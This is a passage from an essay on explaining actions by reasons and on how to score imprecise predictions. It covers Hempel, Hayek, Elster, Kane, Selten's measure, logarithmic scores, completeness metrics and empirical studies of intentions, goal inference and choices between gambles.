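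By this standard, the chess player from the first section has a partial explanation of the computer's move. "It wants to win" explains why the computer played one of the four best moves, but not why it chose that particular move. Hempel thought partial explanations could be fruitful, but that people who offer them tend to overstate how much they have explained.

The economist Friedrich Hayek thought that some sciences should predict a wide class of outcomes. In a 1964 essay on complex phenomena, he argued that an economy or a living thing depends on more particular facts than anyone could collect, but that a theory can still let us predict what kind of pattern will appear. In his Nobel lecture ten years later, he gave the example of a ball game between players of about equal skill. A spectator could probably predict the result if he knew how attentive each player was, and the state of their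 hearts, lungs and muscles, at every moment of the game. He can't know all this, but if he knows the rules, he can say what kinds of action to expect and what kinds not to.

A pattern prediction can still be false. Hayek's example was Darwin's theory of evolution. Nobody can use it to predict which species will appear next, but biologists would have to give it up if horses began to bear young with wings, or if cutting a hind paw off successive generations of dogs eventually led to puppies being born without that paw.

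The philosopher Stephen Toulmin used the theory of evolution as an objection to Hempel, since it seems to explain the origin of species although no scientist has used it to predict a new one. Hempel replied that people overestimate how much the theory explains. He said it doesn't explain why dinosaurs came to exist with their particular features. It could help to explain why they died out, but only if we added many hypotheses about their surroundings and the species they competed with. Someone who had that information in time could also have predicted their extinction, at least as a probability.

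Hayek and Hempel disagree less than they appear to. Hayek said that in such cases we explain only the principle on which something works, not the particular event. So both think we can claim to have explained only as much as we could have predicted. Nadia's reasons support the prediction that she will try to get milk before breakfast unless she wants something else more. This prediction would be false if she had nothing else to do and still turned down a carton her neighbour brought to the door. However, her flatmate has to say beforehand how wide a range of behaviour the pattern covers.

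### Elster's mechanisms

The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster departed further from Hempel. He thought we can often explain an act by a familiar causal pattern even if nobody could have predicted that the pattern would operate. He called such patterns "mechanisms", but many of them involve beliefs, desires and emotions, so they are not causal mechanisms in the sense of the first section. For example, some children of alcoholics drink heavily because they imitate their parents, while others never drink because they react against them. We can explain either outcome afterwards, although we don't know the conditions that lead to one or the other.

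Hempel could treat the son like the patient with skin cancer and say that he was disposed to react against his father, so someone who had known this could have predicted that he would never drink. But with both mechanisms available, we could explain the son's behaviour whether he drank or not, and never be wrong. Elster's kind of explanation therefore needs evidence besides the behaviour it explains. If the son gave up alcohol the day after his father crashed the car, and still leaves the room when people get drunk, he is probably reacting against his father. He probably isn't if he drinks alcohol-free beer at parties and says he just sleeps badly after wine.

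If imitation and reaction are both common, alcoholics' children as a group should include more heavy drinkers and more abstainers than the general population. Suppose that 10 per cent of all adults drink heavily and 20 per cent never drink. Among alcoholics' children, the figures should be higher, perhaps 18 and 30 per cent. A survey of these children that found only 10 and 20 per cent would be evidence against Elster's explanation. So the two mechanisms give us a pattern prediction in Hayek's sense, which could turn out to be false, even though they give us no way to predict what any particular son will do.

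### Explanations without causes

Other philosophers deny that explanations by reasons are causal. Lilian O'Brien argued in 2019 that when we ask why someone did something, we already assume that the act had suitable causes. The answer explains the act by showing what made it rational from the agent's point of view. On this account, an answer can be good even if it wouldn't have let anyone predict the act.

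The philosopher Scott Sehon thinks that we explain an act by its goal, for example by saying that Joan went to the kitchen in order to get a glass of wine. Stoutland's *Common sense psychology and scientific explanation* (2007) sets out the two principles behind Sehon's account. The first is that agents act in ways that are appropriate for achieving their goals, and the second is that their goals are of value. Both principles take into account the agents' circumstances and what they know and want. Sehon would count a cat as an agent, because we can make sense of things like being outdoors having value from its perspective. He wouldn't count a wasp, because its evolution adequately explains what it does.

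Sehon asks which goal makes the most rational sense of what the agent did and would have done, rather than whether the explanation predicts. Joan may have gone to the kitchen to get wine or to get away from a dull guest. To decide between the two goals, we ask whether she would still have gone if the wine had been on the table in front of her. This is a better standard than Dray's, because two goals that make the same act appropriate can differ in what they imply about other situations. But those implications are also predictions that can be tested. Her host could put the wine on the table the next evening and see whether she still goes to the kitchen.

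One of Stoutland's two objections to Sehon is that people often act for a reason without any further goal. A man waves at a friend because the friend waved at him. He is responding to something that has already happened, not trying to bring something about. Someone may swim in the morning simply because she enjoys it.

Stoutland's other objection is that Sehon confuses describing an act with explaining it. If we know that the man moving his arm intends to be waving, we know what he is doing but not why he is waving. He might be returning a greeting or stopping a taxi. We need to know the intention before we can look for the explanation, although in practice we often discover the two together.

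Stoutland thinks that explanations by reasons are often causal, but in a looser sense that does not require strict laws. For him, to explain something is to make it intelligible, and to explain an act we have to understand how the agent saw the situation and what she took to be a reason. This requires a good deal of knowledge about the agent. But making an act intelligible may not be enough to show that the explanation is true. The historian could make the general's withdrawal intelligible from the general's point of view and still be wrong if the general withdrew because he had misread an order.

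### Good reasons on both sides

The philosopher Robert Kane describes a businesswoman who sees an assault in an alley while hurrying to a meeting that matters for her career. She wants to stop and get help, but she also wants to reach the meeting. Suppose she stops, although neither reason is stronger and nothing else she believes or wants settles the matter.

"She wanted to help the victim" is a good answer to why she stopped. If she had gone on, "she didn't want to miss the meeting" would have been an equally good answer to why she went on. But someone who asks why she stopped *rather than* going on wants to know what made the difference. Her wish to help can't be the whole answer, because she would have had both wishes either way.

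Hempel shows that whether an explanation is enough can depend on exactly what we ask. In his example, someone heats a copper rod while stretching it, and the rod gets longer. Either the heat or the stretching is enough to explain why it got longer, but we need both to explain why it got longer by exactly that amount. Similarly, the businesswoman's wish to help may explain why she stopped, but not why she stopped rather than going on.

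The philosopher Richard Double thinks that in such a case the businesswoman's reasons don't explain her choice. He holds that a person's reasoning explains a choice only if it makes that choice more probable than not, and hers gives each choice a probability of one half. This condition is close to Hempel's. It has the awkward consequence that her reasons could explain her stopping if they gave it a probability of 51 per cent, but not if they gave it 49 per cent, although almost nothing about her would be different.

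Kane accepts that the businesswoman's earlier reasons can't explain why she stopped rather than going on, but he denies that this makes her choice irrational or arbitrary. Whichever option she chooses, she acts on a reason she already has, and by choosing she makes it the one she most wants to act on. The philosopher Neil Campbell defends Kane by borrowing a distinction between what triggers an event and what set things up so that the trigger would have that effect. A drop in temperature makes a thermostat switch on the heating, but it has this effect because an electrician wired the thermostat to the boiler. According to Campbell, explaining why someone did one thing rather than another requires citing the second kind of cause. The businesswoman settles which of her two aims comes first only by choosing, so there is no earlier cause of that kind to cite, and its absence is not a fault in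 her reasoning.

An observer who knew everything the businesswoman believed and wanted could only guess whether she would stop, and over many such choices he would be right about half the time. He could still find out whether her wish to help was needed to explain why she stopped, by asking what she would have done if the alley had been empty. The answer would not tell him why she stopped rather than going on. He might learn that she still felt ashamed of walking past someone in trouble the week before, but that would mean her reasons were not evenly balanced. The difference might also have been some fact about her brain that was not a reason. If Kane is right that such choices are undetermined, even a complete account of her brain up to that moment would not have shown which she would choose.

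## How to score an imprecise prediction

A prediction that Kane's businesswoman would either stop or walk on would be certain to be right, but nobody would learn anything from it. The philosopher Karl Popper wrote in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959) that "the more a statement forbids, the more it says about the world of experience". In his sense, a statement forbids an outcome if that outcome would show the statement to be false.

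"All planets move in circles" forbids more than "All planets move in ellipses", because a circle is only one kind of ellipse. An elongated orbit would refute the first claim but not the second. Popper concluded that a statement becomes less probable as it forbids more, but he still wanted scientists to look for theories that forbid as much as possible without being false.

Popper's comparison works only if one statement forbids everything the other forbids and more. A chess player's prediction of one particular move forbids more than a prediction that allows that move and three others. But if the single move is not among the other prediction's four, each prediction allows something the other forbids, and the two can't be compared this way. Nor can we use the comparison to decide how many wrong predictions to accept in exchange for greater precision, so we need a score.

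### Fitting the record

In *How persuasive is a good fit?* (2000), the psychologists Roberts and Pashler criticised their colleagues for believing theories because of their close fit to the data. These theories have free parameters, which are numbers that the theory leaves open and the researcher sets to match the results. A close fit may therefore show only that the theory could have fitted almost anything.

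Suppose Nadia's flatmate records whether she went to the shop on each of ten evenings when she was out of milk and a film was on. His theory is that she goes if she wants milk more than she wants to see the film. If he may choose a new strength for her desire for milk each evening, he can fit the record perfectly, but he could have fitted any of the 1,024 possible records equally well.

Now suppose that he ranks the ten films beforehand by how much she will want to see them, and assumes that she wants milk equally on every evening. He can still choose how strong her desire for milk is. But whatever strength he chooses, she must go out on the evenings with the films she least wants to see and stay in on the rest, so his theory allows only 11 records, one for each number of trips from zero to ten. If her actual record is one of these 11, he has some reason to believe the theory.

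Roberts and Pashler say that a reader needs to know three things besides the fit. The first is how much the theory could not have fitted, which here is 1,013 records. The second is how firmly the data exclude those records. If the flatmate was away on four of the evenings and guessed what Nadia did, the data may not exclude them at all. The third is whether any other result was likely. If all ten films were dreadful, everyone would have expected Nadia to go out every time, whatever their theory.

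Roberts and Pashler also said they knew of no theory supported mainly by good fits that had led to demonstrable progress. Rodgers and Rowe offered six examples. In their *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)*, Roberts and Pashler answered that in the three from outside psychology, including Kepler's, everyone could see what the theory ruled out, and that the three from psychology were flawed. Roberts and Pashler's failure to find an example is weak evidence, since they also decided what counted as one. But the argument about Nadia's ten evenings doesn't depend on that evidence.

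### Selten's measure

Some theories predict only that the outcome will fall within a certain set. For example, a theory of bargaining may predict that two people will reach some agreement that neither could improve on without making the other worse off. Hildebrand, Laing and Rosenthal argued that researchers should judge such a theory on its precision as well as its error rate.

The German economist Reinhard Selten and his co-author Krischker combined the two in a single number in 1983. Selten (1989), in *Properties of a Measure of Predictive Success*, gives it as

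*m* = *r* − *a*

where *r* is the hit rate (another name for accuracy) and *a* is the area, the proportion of all possible outcomes that the theory allows.

The prediction that the chess computer will make some legal move scores 1 − 1 = 0. A player who picks four of the 30 moves at random also scores about zero, since he is right about four times in 30. A player who names a single move and is always right scores 29/30, or 0.97. A negative score means the predictor did worse than chance.

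Selten compared this measure with two others that researchers had used, *r*/*a* and (*r* − *a*)/(1 − *a*). Both give odd results in chess. Suppose that one player lists four moves and is right 80 per cent of the time, while another names one move and is right 25 per cent of the time. On *r*/*a*, the first player scores 6 and the second scores 7.5, despite being wrong three times out of four. If a third player rules out only one absurd move, which the computer never makes, and allows the other 29, she scores 1 on (*r* − *a*)/(1 − *a*), the highest possible score, but only 0.03 on Selten's measure.

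Selten also set out requirements that he thought a measure depending only on *r* and *a* should meet. He proved that one group of them determines how the measure ranks theories, and that another group also determines the relative sizes of the gaps between theories. Both groups lead to *r* − *a*, apart from changes of scale. Subtraction is therefore more than a convenient choice, though the proof can't persuade anyone who rejects the requirements.

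Outside games, the area depends on how finely we divide the outcomes, and Popper warned that any measure of how much all statements forbid must contain an arbitrary element. Suppose Nadia might go to the shop, borrow milk, order it or do nothing about it. Her flatmate predicts that she will go to the shop or borrow some, and he is right on 90 per cent of evenings. He has allowed two outcomes out of four, so the area is 0.5 and he scores 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. If we now divide "do nothing about it" into watching the film, having a bath and going to bed, there are six outcomes and his score rises to 0.57, although his prediction is the same. We can use Selten's measure to compare two people who predict from the same list of outcomes, but a score of 0.57 means little by itself.

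### The logarithmic score

A predictor can also give each outcome a probability instead of dividing outcomes into those she allows and those she doesn't. The logarithmic score then depends on the probability she gave to what happened. To find how much better she did than chance, we divide this probability by the probability of guessing that outcome at random and take the base-2 logarithm, which gives a result in bits. She gains one bit if she gave the outcome twice its chance probability, gains two bits if she gave it four times that, and loses one bit if she gave it half. Her score is the average over many predictions.

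Suppose the computer's opponent predicts its move from the goals and knowledge she attributes to it. Her prediction allows four of the 30 moves, and this time her hit rate is 80 per cent. A rival who has studied the program's old games names one move and is right 55 per cent of the time. On Selten's measure she scores 0.80 − 4/30 = 0.67, and he scores 0.55 − 1/30 = 0.52.

Before we can work out the logarithmic score, we have to turn their lists into probabilities. The simplest way is to share each player's hit rate equally among the moves on the list, and to share the remainder equally among the other moves. The opponent then gives each of her four moves a probability of 20 per cent, which is six times chance, and each of the other 26 moves about 0.77 per cent. She gains 2.58 bits when she is right and loses 2.12 when she is wrong, so on average she gains

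0.80 × 2.58 − 0.20 × 2.12 = 1.64 bits.

The rival gives his one move 55 per cent, which is 16.5 times chance, and each of the other 29 about 1.55 per cent. He gains 4.04 bits when he is right and loses 1.10 when he is wrong, so his average is

0.55 × 4.04 − 0.45 × 1.10 = 1.73 bits.

He therefore does better than her on the logarithmic score but worse on Selten's measure. If his hit rate were only 50 per cent, she would do better on both.

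| Prediction | Moves allowed, out of 30 | Hit rate | Selten's measure | Logarithmic score, in bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From the computer's reasons | 4 | 80% | 0.67 | 1.64 |
| Rival | 1 | 55% | 0.52 | 1.73 |
| Rival, if less accurate | 1 | 50% | 0.47 | 1.48 |

The scores disagree because they give different rewards for cutting a list from four moves to one. On Selten's measure, each move removed adds 1/30, so removing three adds 0.10, which is less than the 0.25 the rival loses in hit rate. The logarithmic score depends on the proportion by which a list shrinks. For a player who is always right, going from 30 moves to four adds 2.9 bits, and going from four to one adds another 2. The rival needs a hit rate of 70 per cent to draw level with the opponent on Selten's measure, but only a little over 53 per cent on the logarithmic score.

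The right score depends on what the prediction is for. Suppose the opponent uses the computer's thinking time to prepare a reply to every move on her list, and each reply takes equally long. Three extra replies are well worth preparing if they make her ready in 80 positions out of 100 instead of 55. Selten's measure suits this case because her preparation time rises in proportion to the length of the list.

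Suppose that a friend wants to find out which move the computer made by asking yes-or-no questions. If all 30 moves are equally likely, he needs about 4.9 questions on average, provided that he can combine the questions for many moves efficiently. He needs about 3.26 if he uses the opponent's probabilities and 3.18 if he uses the rival's. The logarithmic score measures how many questions the probabilities save him. It also determines how fast a gambler's money grows if he bets his whole stake again and again at odds set at chance.

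The rival's lead on the logarithmic score is only 0.08 bits, and over 100 positions luck could easily reverse it. The lead also depends on how we turned the lists into probabilities. *A Further Investigation of Selten's Measure of Predictive Success* distinguishes two basic ways of judging how well a theory fits. One uses probabilities, and the other, which includes Selten's measure, treats the theory as deterministic. People who explain acts by reasons seldom give probabilities, so anyone using the logarithmic score has to add them.

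Sharing the probability equally was unfair to the opponent if she had some idea which of the four moves she predicted was the most likely. Suppose she gives them 50, 15, 10 and 5 per cent, and the computer plays them that often. Her score rises from 1.64 to 2.04 bits, well above the rival's. So it may be worth asking a predictor to rank the outcomes she allows before arguing about which score to use.

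The logarithmic score also penalises overconfidence heavily. If the opponent had claimed to be 95 per cent sure of her list but still been right only 80 per cent of the time, her score would have fallen to 1.44 bits. If she had called the other 26 moves impossible, she would have incurred an infinite loss the first time one of them was played. On Selten's measure, a miss lowers her score by the same amount however confident she was.

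In *How to Evaluate Behavioral Models*, d'Eon, Greenwood and colleagues (2023) found little agreement among people who model human behaviour about which score to use. Some count errors, others use the logarithmic score, and others use the Brier score, which averages the squared differences between the stated probabilities and what happened. Like Selten, d'Eon and colleagues tried to settle the choice by setting out requirements that a good score should meet.

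### Whether shoppers are rational

Selten's measure is useful for testing the assumption that people act rationally on what they want, because that often allows a wide range of behaviour. Economists can test this assumption on household purchases without knowing what anyone in the household wants. They check whether any stable set of preferences would make each purchase the best that the household could afford (Crawford and De Rock, 2013, *Empirical Revealed Preference*).

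Suppose potatoes cost £1 a kilo and rice costs £2 a kilo in March. A household spends £10 on two kilos of potatoes and four of rice. In April the prices are swapped, and it spends £10 on four kilos of potatoes and two of rice. In each month it could have bought the other month's shopping for £8 and had £2 left. Its March choice therefore implies that it prefers the March shopping, but its April choice implies the opposite. If the household prefers more food to less, no stable preferences fit both choices, so it fails the test.

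The test allows a rational household a range of purchases in April. Given what this one bought in March, it would have passed with any £10 worth of shopping that included no more than 3⅓ kilos of potatoes. The household could have afforded five kilos, so the test allows two thirds of the ways it could have divided its money. If we treat all the possible divisions as equally likely, the area is 0.67. Even if 80 per cent of households passed, Selten's measure would be only 0.13.

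Some households can't fail the test. Suppose this one had spent £30 in April. Whatever it bought would have cost at least £15 at March prices, and it had only £10 to spend in March. Its March choice therefore doesn't show whether it preferred the March shopping to the April shopping, so the two choices can't conflict.

Beatty and Crawford (2010), in *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand?*, applied Selten's measure to a large, nationally representative survey that followed Spanish consumers over time, to find out whether passing the test was a triumph for economic theory or a sign that "almost anything goes". Economists usually estimate the area for such a test by simulating many random ways of spending each household's budget and counting how often the random purchases pass. If 95 per cent of real households passed and 92 per cent of random purchases did too, for example,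 the score would be 0.03. Beatty and Crawford concluded that allowing for how easy the test is to pass can radically change our view of how well the theory performs.

A score near zero shows that the households' purchases gave them little opportunity to reveal any irrationality, not that they were irrational. Researchers can make the test harder by collecting more purchases from each household, which Crawford and De Rock note tends to shrink the range of rational choices. They could also assume something about what the household wants, such as that it needs rice for a child who can't eat potatoes. An intentional explanation usually includes assumptions of this kind, so it can rule out much more than the bare claim that people are rational.

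### How much there was to predict

Selten's measure and the logarithmic score both compare a predictor with chance, but neither shows how well anyone could have done. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, point out that an accuracy of 55 per cent would be strikingly good for predicting whether a share will rise from its past returns, and terrible for predicting how the Earth will move. They propose a measure called completeness:

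completeness = (error of a naive rule − error of the theory) / (error of the naive rule − error of the best possible rule)

The naive rule is a simple one, such as guessing at random. The best possible rule predicts as well as anyone could with the same information. A theory that predicts no better than the naive rule is 0 per cent complete, and one that predicts as well as the best possible rule is 100 per cent complete.

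For the rival who names one chess move, the naive rule is to pick a move at random, which is right one time in 30. If the computer always makes the same move in the same position, someone who knew the program could predict every move. The rival is right 55 per cent of the time, so his theory would be 53 per cent complete. But if the program chooses at random among moves it rates about equally, so that nobody could be right more than 60 per cent of the time, the same theory would be 91 per cent complete, and he would gain little by looking for a better one.

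Fudenberg and colleagues applied the measure to predictions of how people value gambles. Their data contained 8,906 answers from 179 students in Zurich, who considered 50 lotteries, each with two possible outcomes, and stated the lowest certain payment they would prefer to each lottery. The naive rule predicted that the students would value every lottery at its average pay-out. To estimate the best possible rule, the researchers used table lookup, which predicts each answer by averaging other answers to the same lottery.

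The study tested two theories. According to expected utility theory, people weight the value they put on each prize by its probability. The version in the study had one free parameter, for how a person's valuation of money changes with the amount. According to cumulative prospect theory, people treat gains and losses separately and may give probabilities more or less weight than they should. That theory had four free parameters.

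The average squared error was 103.81 for the naive rule, 99.67 for expected utility theory, 67.38 for prospect theory and 65.58 for table lookup. Expected utility theory was therefore only 11 per cent complete, while prospect theory was 95 per cent complete. Prospect theory's typical error (the square root of its average squared error) was still about 8.2, compared with 10.2 for the naive rule. Most of the remaining error arose because different students gave different answers to the same lottery, which no rule based only on the lottery can predict. To do much better, a theorist would need to know something about each student, such as how they had valued other lotteries.

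The 95 per cent result applies only to these lotteries and this information. Fudenberg and colleagues warn that prospect theory might do worse on lotteries with more than two outcomes. Table lookup also needs many answers to each question, so it can't find the best possible prediction of whether Nadia will go out on a particular evening. Researchers who test AI systems' explanations of their own answers use a score of similar form, called normalised simulatability gain.

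A model can get a high completeness score because it is flexible enough to fit almost any data, which is the problem Roberts and Pashler raised. Table lookup is 100 per cent complete by definition. It rules nothing out, so it would get the same score whatever the students had answered. Fudenberg and colleagues admit that they can't tell from their data whether prospect theory did well because it describes people correctly or because its four parameters make it flexible enough to match table lookup.

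*How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore adds a companion measure, restrictiveness. To measure it, a researcher generates many random data sets, fits the theory to each as closely as possible, and compares the remaining errors with those of the naive rule. A theory that closely fits nearly all of the random data is not restrictive. Ideally, a theory fits real behaviour closely but fits the random data badly.

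Selten's area also measures how much a theory rules out, but it counts only the data that the theory could fit exactly. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) objects that two models can have the same area even if only one captures a clear regularity. For example, the flatmate's theory about dull films allowed 11 of the 1,024 possible records of Nadia's evenings. An arbitrary list of 11 records would have the same area, but it need not describe any pattern in her behaviour.

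The same paper notes that machine-learning models generally achieve high completeness because they are flexible, and suggests that theorists can often gain completeness only by giving up some restrictiveness. It recommends comparing models on both measures and discarding any model that another beats on both. The choice among the remaining models would again depend on what we wanted the predictions for.

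Completeness also scores a theory using the parameters that fit best, which the researcher finds by looking at the data. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) proposes a version for theories that also assign a probability to each setting of their parameters. A theory scores lower on this version if it assigns a high probability to settings that predict badly. After ten evenings, Nadia's flatmate might find that one strength of desire for milk fits her behaviour very well. If he had said beforehand only that she wanted milk somewhere between slightly and desperately, the new version would also count the poor predictions from the other strengths in that range.

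## How well reasons predict people

Calculating the scores in the previous section requires a list of predictions and outcomes, which hardly anybody keeps for everyday life. Jerry Fodor thought everyday prediction was so obviously successful that nobody needed a list. In *Psychosemantics* (1987), he claims that we predict people better than we predict the weather. He imagines that a stranger phones him in New York from Arizona and asks whether he would like to lecture there next Tuesday. Fodor says he will be at the airport on the 3 p.m. flight. They say nothing more, but on Tuesday Fodor gets off the plane and the stranger is there to meet him.

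The stranger's prediction is precise, allowing only one place and roughly one hour, and such predictions usually come true. But "people usually do what they say they will do" gives the same prediction without mentioning beliefs or desires. The predictions differ if the airline moves the flight to 5 p.m. and tells only the passengers. Someone who considers what each man believes will predict that Fodor arrives at five and that the stranger waits for him from three, while someone who relies only on the rule about keeping one's word will predict that both are there at three. Most people would easily make the better prediction, the one based on beliefs, so Fodor's example is stronger than it first looks.

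### Churchland's complaint

In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981), the philosopher Paul Churchland calls the average person's success at predicting other people "remarkable". He nevertheless defends eliminative materialism, the view that common-sense psychology is a false theory and that neuroscientists will eventually replace it, along with its beliefs and desires.

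One of his three reasons is that the theory leaves a great deal unexplained, including mental illness, sleep, memory, perceptual illusions and the ability to catch a ball on the run. He thought it was especially bad at explaining learning. It describes learning as storing and manipulating beliefs, but an infant has to learn how to do that too, and that earlier learning can't itself consist of storing and manipulating beliefs.

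Churchland also argued that common-sense psychology has stagnated. People once explained the behaviour of the wind and the sea by attributing anger to them, but now they explain only humans and the higher animals this way. He thought we are hardly better at explaining even their behaviour than Sophocles was. Finally, he argued that beliefs and desires don't fit into the account of human beings that physicists, biologists and neuroscientists are building together. He compared common-sense psychology to alchemy. Alchemists could control some reactions, but this was due more to craft learned from a master than to their theory of spirits in matter.

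In *Folk Psychology is Here to Stay*, Horgan and Woodward (1985) answer all three charges. They see no reason for a theory of why people act to also explain sleep or how we catch a ball. Early students of optics held themselves back by trying to explain facts that belong to the physiology of vision. Psychologists have also built detailed theories of memory, perception and learning from concepts much like belief and desire.

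Horgan and Woodward answer the charge of stagnation by suggesting that people now explain behaviour more by situations and less by fixed character than they did in the eighteenth century, and appeal more often to unconscious motives. Their evidence for the first of these shifts is thin, since it consists of a contrast between Jane Austen and the novelist John Barth. Their better argument is that most of us, like detectives, use common-sense psychology to explain particular acts rather than to discover new laws. People have made judgements such as "the rock broke the pot" for thousands of years, and nobody thinks these are false because they haven't improved.

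They answer the last charge by arguing that a theory can be true even if nobody can translate it into neuroscience. They appeal to Davidson's view that mental events are also physical events. If he is right, the belief that made Fodor board the plane could be an event in his brain even if the word "belief" never appears in a neuroscience textbook.

Horgan and Woodward seem to have the better argument on all three points. Even if folk psychology had a bad record of prediction, that alone would not establish Churchland's conclusion. Stich and Ravenscroft (1993), in *What is Folk Psychology?*, distinguish the claim that folk psychology is seriously mistaken from the claim that beliefs and desires don't exist, and note that both supporters and critics of eliminative materialism sometimes seem to assume that the first establishes the second. Gall (2014), in *Commonsense Psychology*, considers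 common-sense psychology a practice of explaining rather than a theory. If so, it could, like carpentry, stay the same for centuries without being a failed science.

But Churchland also suspected that common-sense psychology succeeds mainly through "selective application and forced interpretation". We remember the appointments people kept, and when somebody breaks one, we decide that he can't have wanted to come. This suspicion is reasonable, and more examples like Fodor's won't remove it. Testing it requires asking people beforehand what they want, believe or intend, and then counting how often they act as their answers predict.

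### Intentions and behaviour

Social psychologists have often tested how well people's reasons predict their behaviour. In 1967 Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen proposed the theory of reasoned action, which uses a questionnaire to measure the kinds of reasons people give in everyday explanations. To predict whether people will go to the gym next month, for example, a researcher asks each person what he thinks going would lead to and how much he would like those results. She also asks whether people who matter to him think he should go, and how much he cares what they think. According to the theory, a weighted sum of these answers predicts how strongly he intends to go, and his intention predicts whether he does.

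In 2002 the psychologist Paschal Sheeran combined the results of earlier reviews, covering 422 studies, and found an average correlation of 0.53 between intentions and behaviour. Intentions therefore explained 28 per cent of the variance in behaviour (0.53 squared). This means that predicting each person's behaviour from their intention would give an average squared error 28 per cent lower than predicting the group's average for everyone.

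Intentions can leave 72 per cent of the variance in behaviour unexplained and still predict correctly what most people will do. If half the people in a study intend to go to the gym and half the people in the study go, a correlation of 0.53 means that intentions predict correctly for about 76 people in 100. The proportion of variance explained also depends on how much people differ in what they do. Suppose a host invites 100 guests. Of the 98 who say they will come, 95 do, and of the two who say they won't, one does. Their stated intentions predict correctly for 96 of the 100 guests but explain only 11 per cent of the variance, because almost everyone came.

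Unlike most of the people in Sheeran's studies, the guests resemble Fodor's stranger. Researchers tend to study exercise, diet and medical screening, where people often fail to do what they intend. They have little reason to study intentions that people nearly always carry out, such as going home after work. So Fodor's impression that we are nearly always right and Sheeran's 28 per cent can both be correct, because they come from different samples of behaviour.

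Sheeran also found that intentions predicted what people would not do much better than what they would do. In the health studies he broke down this way, about 7 per cent of people who did not intend to act did so anyway, but only about 53 per cent of those who intended to act did. An intention to be screened for cancer is therefore a little like syphilis in Scriven's example, since few people are screened without intending to be, but many who intend to be screened are not.

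A correlation between intentions and behaviour can't show that intentions affect behaviour. Someone who has gone to the gym every week for years will probably say she intends to go next week, and will probably go, but she might go out of habit whatever she intended. In 2006, Thomas Webb and Sheeran therefore reviewed 47 experiments in which researchers had changed one group's intentions, for instance by telling its members about the benefits of exercise, and then compared its behaviour with another group's.

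On average, the experiments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and changed behaviour by 0.36. If the results followed a bell curve, a typical person in the treated group had a stronger intention than about 75 per cent of the comparison group, but acted more than about 64 per cent of them. Changing what people intend therefore seems to change what they do, but by roughly half as much. The true effect of intentions could be larger, because people who have just heard a talk about exercise may overstate their intention to please the researcher. It could also be smaller, because the talk may have led some people to exercise without changing their intentions, for example by telling them that there was a gym next door.

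Predictions improve when the researcher asks about the exact behaviour she will measure, when people don't change their minds in the meantime, and when the behaviour is under their control. "Do you intend to swim at the local pool on Thursday?" is a better question than "Do you intend to get fit?" Failing to meet these conditions leaves some of the gaps between a want and an act that made it hard to predict whether Nadia would buy milk. The evidence fits Davidson's view that a predictor can fill many of these gaps but not all. Because the people in these studies stated their intentions beforehand, the evidence doesn't fit Churchland's suspicion that the success comes mostly from interpreting behaviour afterwards.

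### How people work out what others want

To predict what people will do in everyday life, we also have to work out what they want without surveying them. In 2009 Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum published a mathematical model of how we do this, called inverse planning. It reverses the usual step from a goal to an action, starting with what someone did and inferring which goal would have made it sensible.

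The model uses Bayes' rule:

P(goal | path) ∝ P(path | goal) × P(goal)

The probability that someone has a certain goal, given the path she took, is proportional to the probability that she would take that path if she had the goal, times the probability of that goal before her path was observed. Suppose a woman leaves her house and is equally likely to be going to the bakery, the park or the bank. She would turn left 90 per cent of the time if she were going to the bakery, 50 per cent if she were going to the park and 10 per cent if she were going to the bank. When she turns left, the probability that she is going to the bakery rises from 33 to 60 per cent, and the probability for the bank falls to 7 per cent. It doesn't reach zero because, in this model, people usually take an efficient route but sometimes don't.

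Baker and colleagues showed volunteers a figure moving around a map with several destinations, and asked at various points how likely it was to be heading for each. Their model's probabilities closely matched the volunteers' answers. In a later version, a hungry student walks past one food truck to see what is parked behind a building, and then turns back. Volunteers concluded that his favourite truck was one that wasn't there, and that he had thought it might be. The model's inferences resembled the volunteers', more closely for what he wanted than for what he believed.

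These experiments are good evidence that people attribute beliefs and desires in an orderly way that we can write down as probabilities, but not that people act as the model assumes. The researchers designed the figure's movements, so the model wasn't predicting anyone's actual behaviour. If real walkers mostly followed habit, volunteers might still interpret them as efficient planners, and the model would match the volunteers' answers just as well.

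### Gambles and flexible predictors

The largest comparisons involving actual behaviour concern choices between gambles. In 2021 Joshua Peterson and colleagues published people's choices in more than 10,000 such problems. They used these choices to train neural networks (programs that adjust many numerical settings until their output matches the data) to predict what share of people would choose each option.

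Their best model, Mixture of Theories, allowed for people valuing prizes and weighing probabilities differently from one gamble to another. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, give its average squared error as 0.0113, compared with 0.0204 for a version of prospect theory whose details a neural network had filled in. Mixture of Theories therefore had a squared error 45 per cent lower, and was typically wrong by about 11 percentage points rather than about 14. Fudenberg and colleagues' warning that prospect theory might do worse on other lotteries seems to have been right.

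However, Mixture of Theories still assumes that people put values on prizes and take account of how likely they are. It improved on an explanation based on what people want and expect by making it more flexible, so it hardly counts as evidence that we can do without such explanations. It also predicted the share of people who would choose each option, which is easier than predicting each person's choice. Someone who knew that exactly 71 per cent of people choose option B, and so predicted B for everyone, would still be wrong about 29 per cent of them.

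Centaur, published by Marcel Binz and colleagues in 2025, has much less psychology built into it. It is a large language model, a program trained to predict the next piece of a text. The researchers trained it further on transcripts of about 160 psychological experiments. It predicted the choices of new participants better than models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks.

Critics accept that Centaur predicts well but doubt that it tells us much about the mind. Zhu and colleagues, citing the psychologists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman, say that a deeper understanding of human thought requires more than matching behaviour. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues pointed out that Centaur could repeat strings of digits far longer than anyone can remember. So Centaur may use a process quite unlike people's own to predict their choices in the experiments it was trained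 on.

A successful prediction can leave out why someone made a choice. In one of the problems that Zhu and colleagues describe, option A is $27 for certain, and option B is a 90 per cent chance of $25 and a 10 per cent chance of $92. Three people might all choose B for different reasons. Ana chooses whichever option pays more on average. Ben treats a 10 per cent chance as if it were 20 per cent. Cara accepts any gamble that can't leave her more than $5 worse off than the certain amount. The table shows their choices when option A stays the same but option B changes.

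| Option B | Average pay-out | Ana | Ben | Cara |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% chance of $25, 10% chance of $92 | $31.70 | B | B | B |
| 90% chance of $25, 10% chance of $40 | $26.50 | A | B | B |
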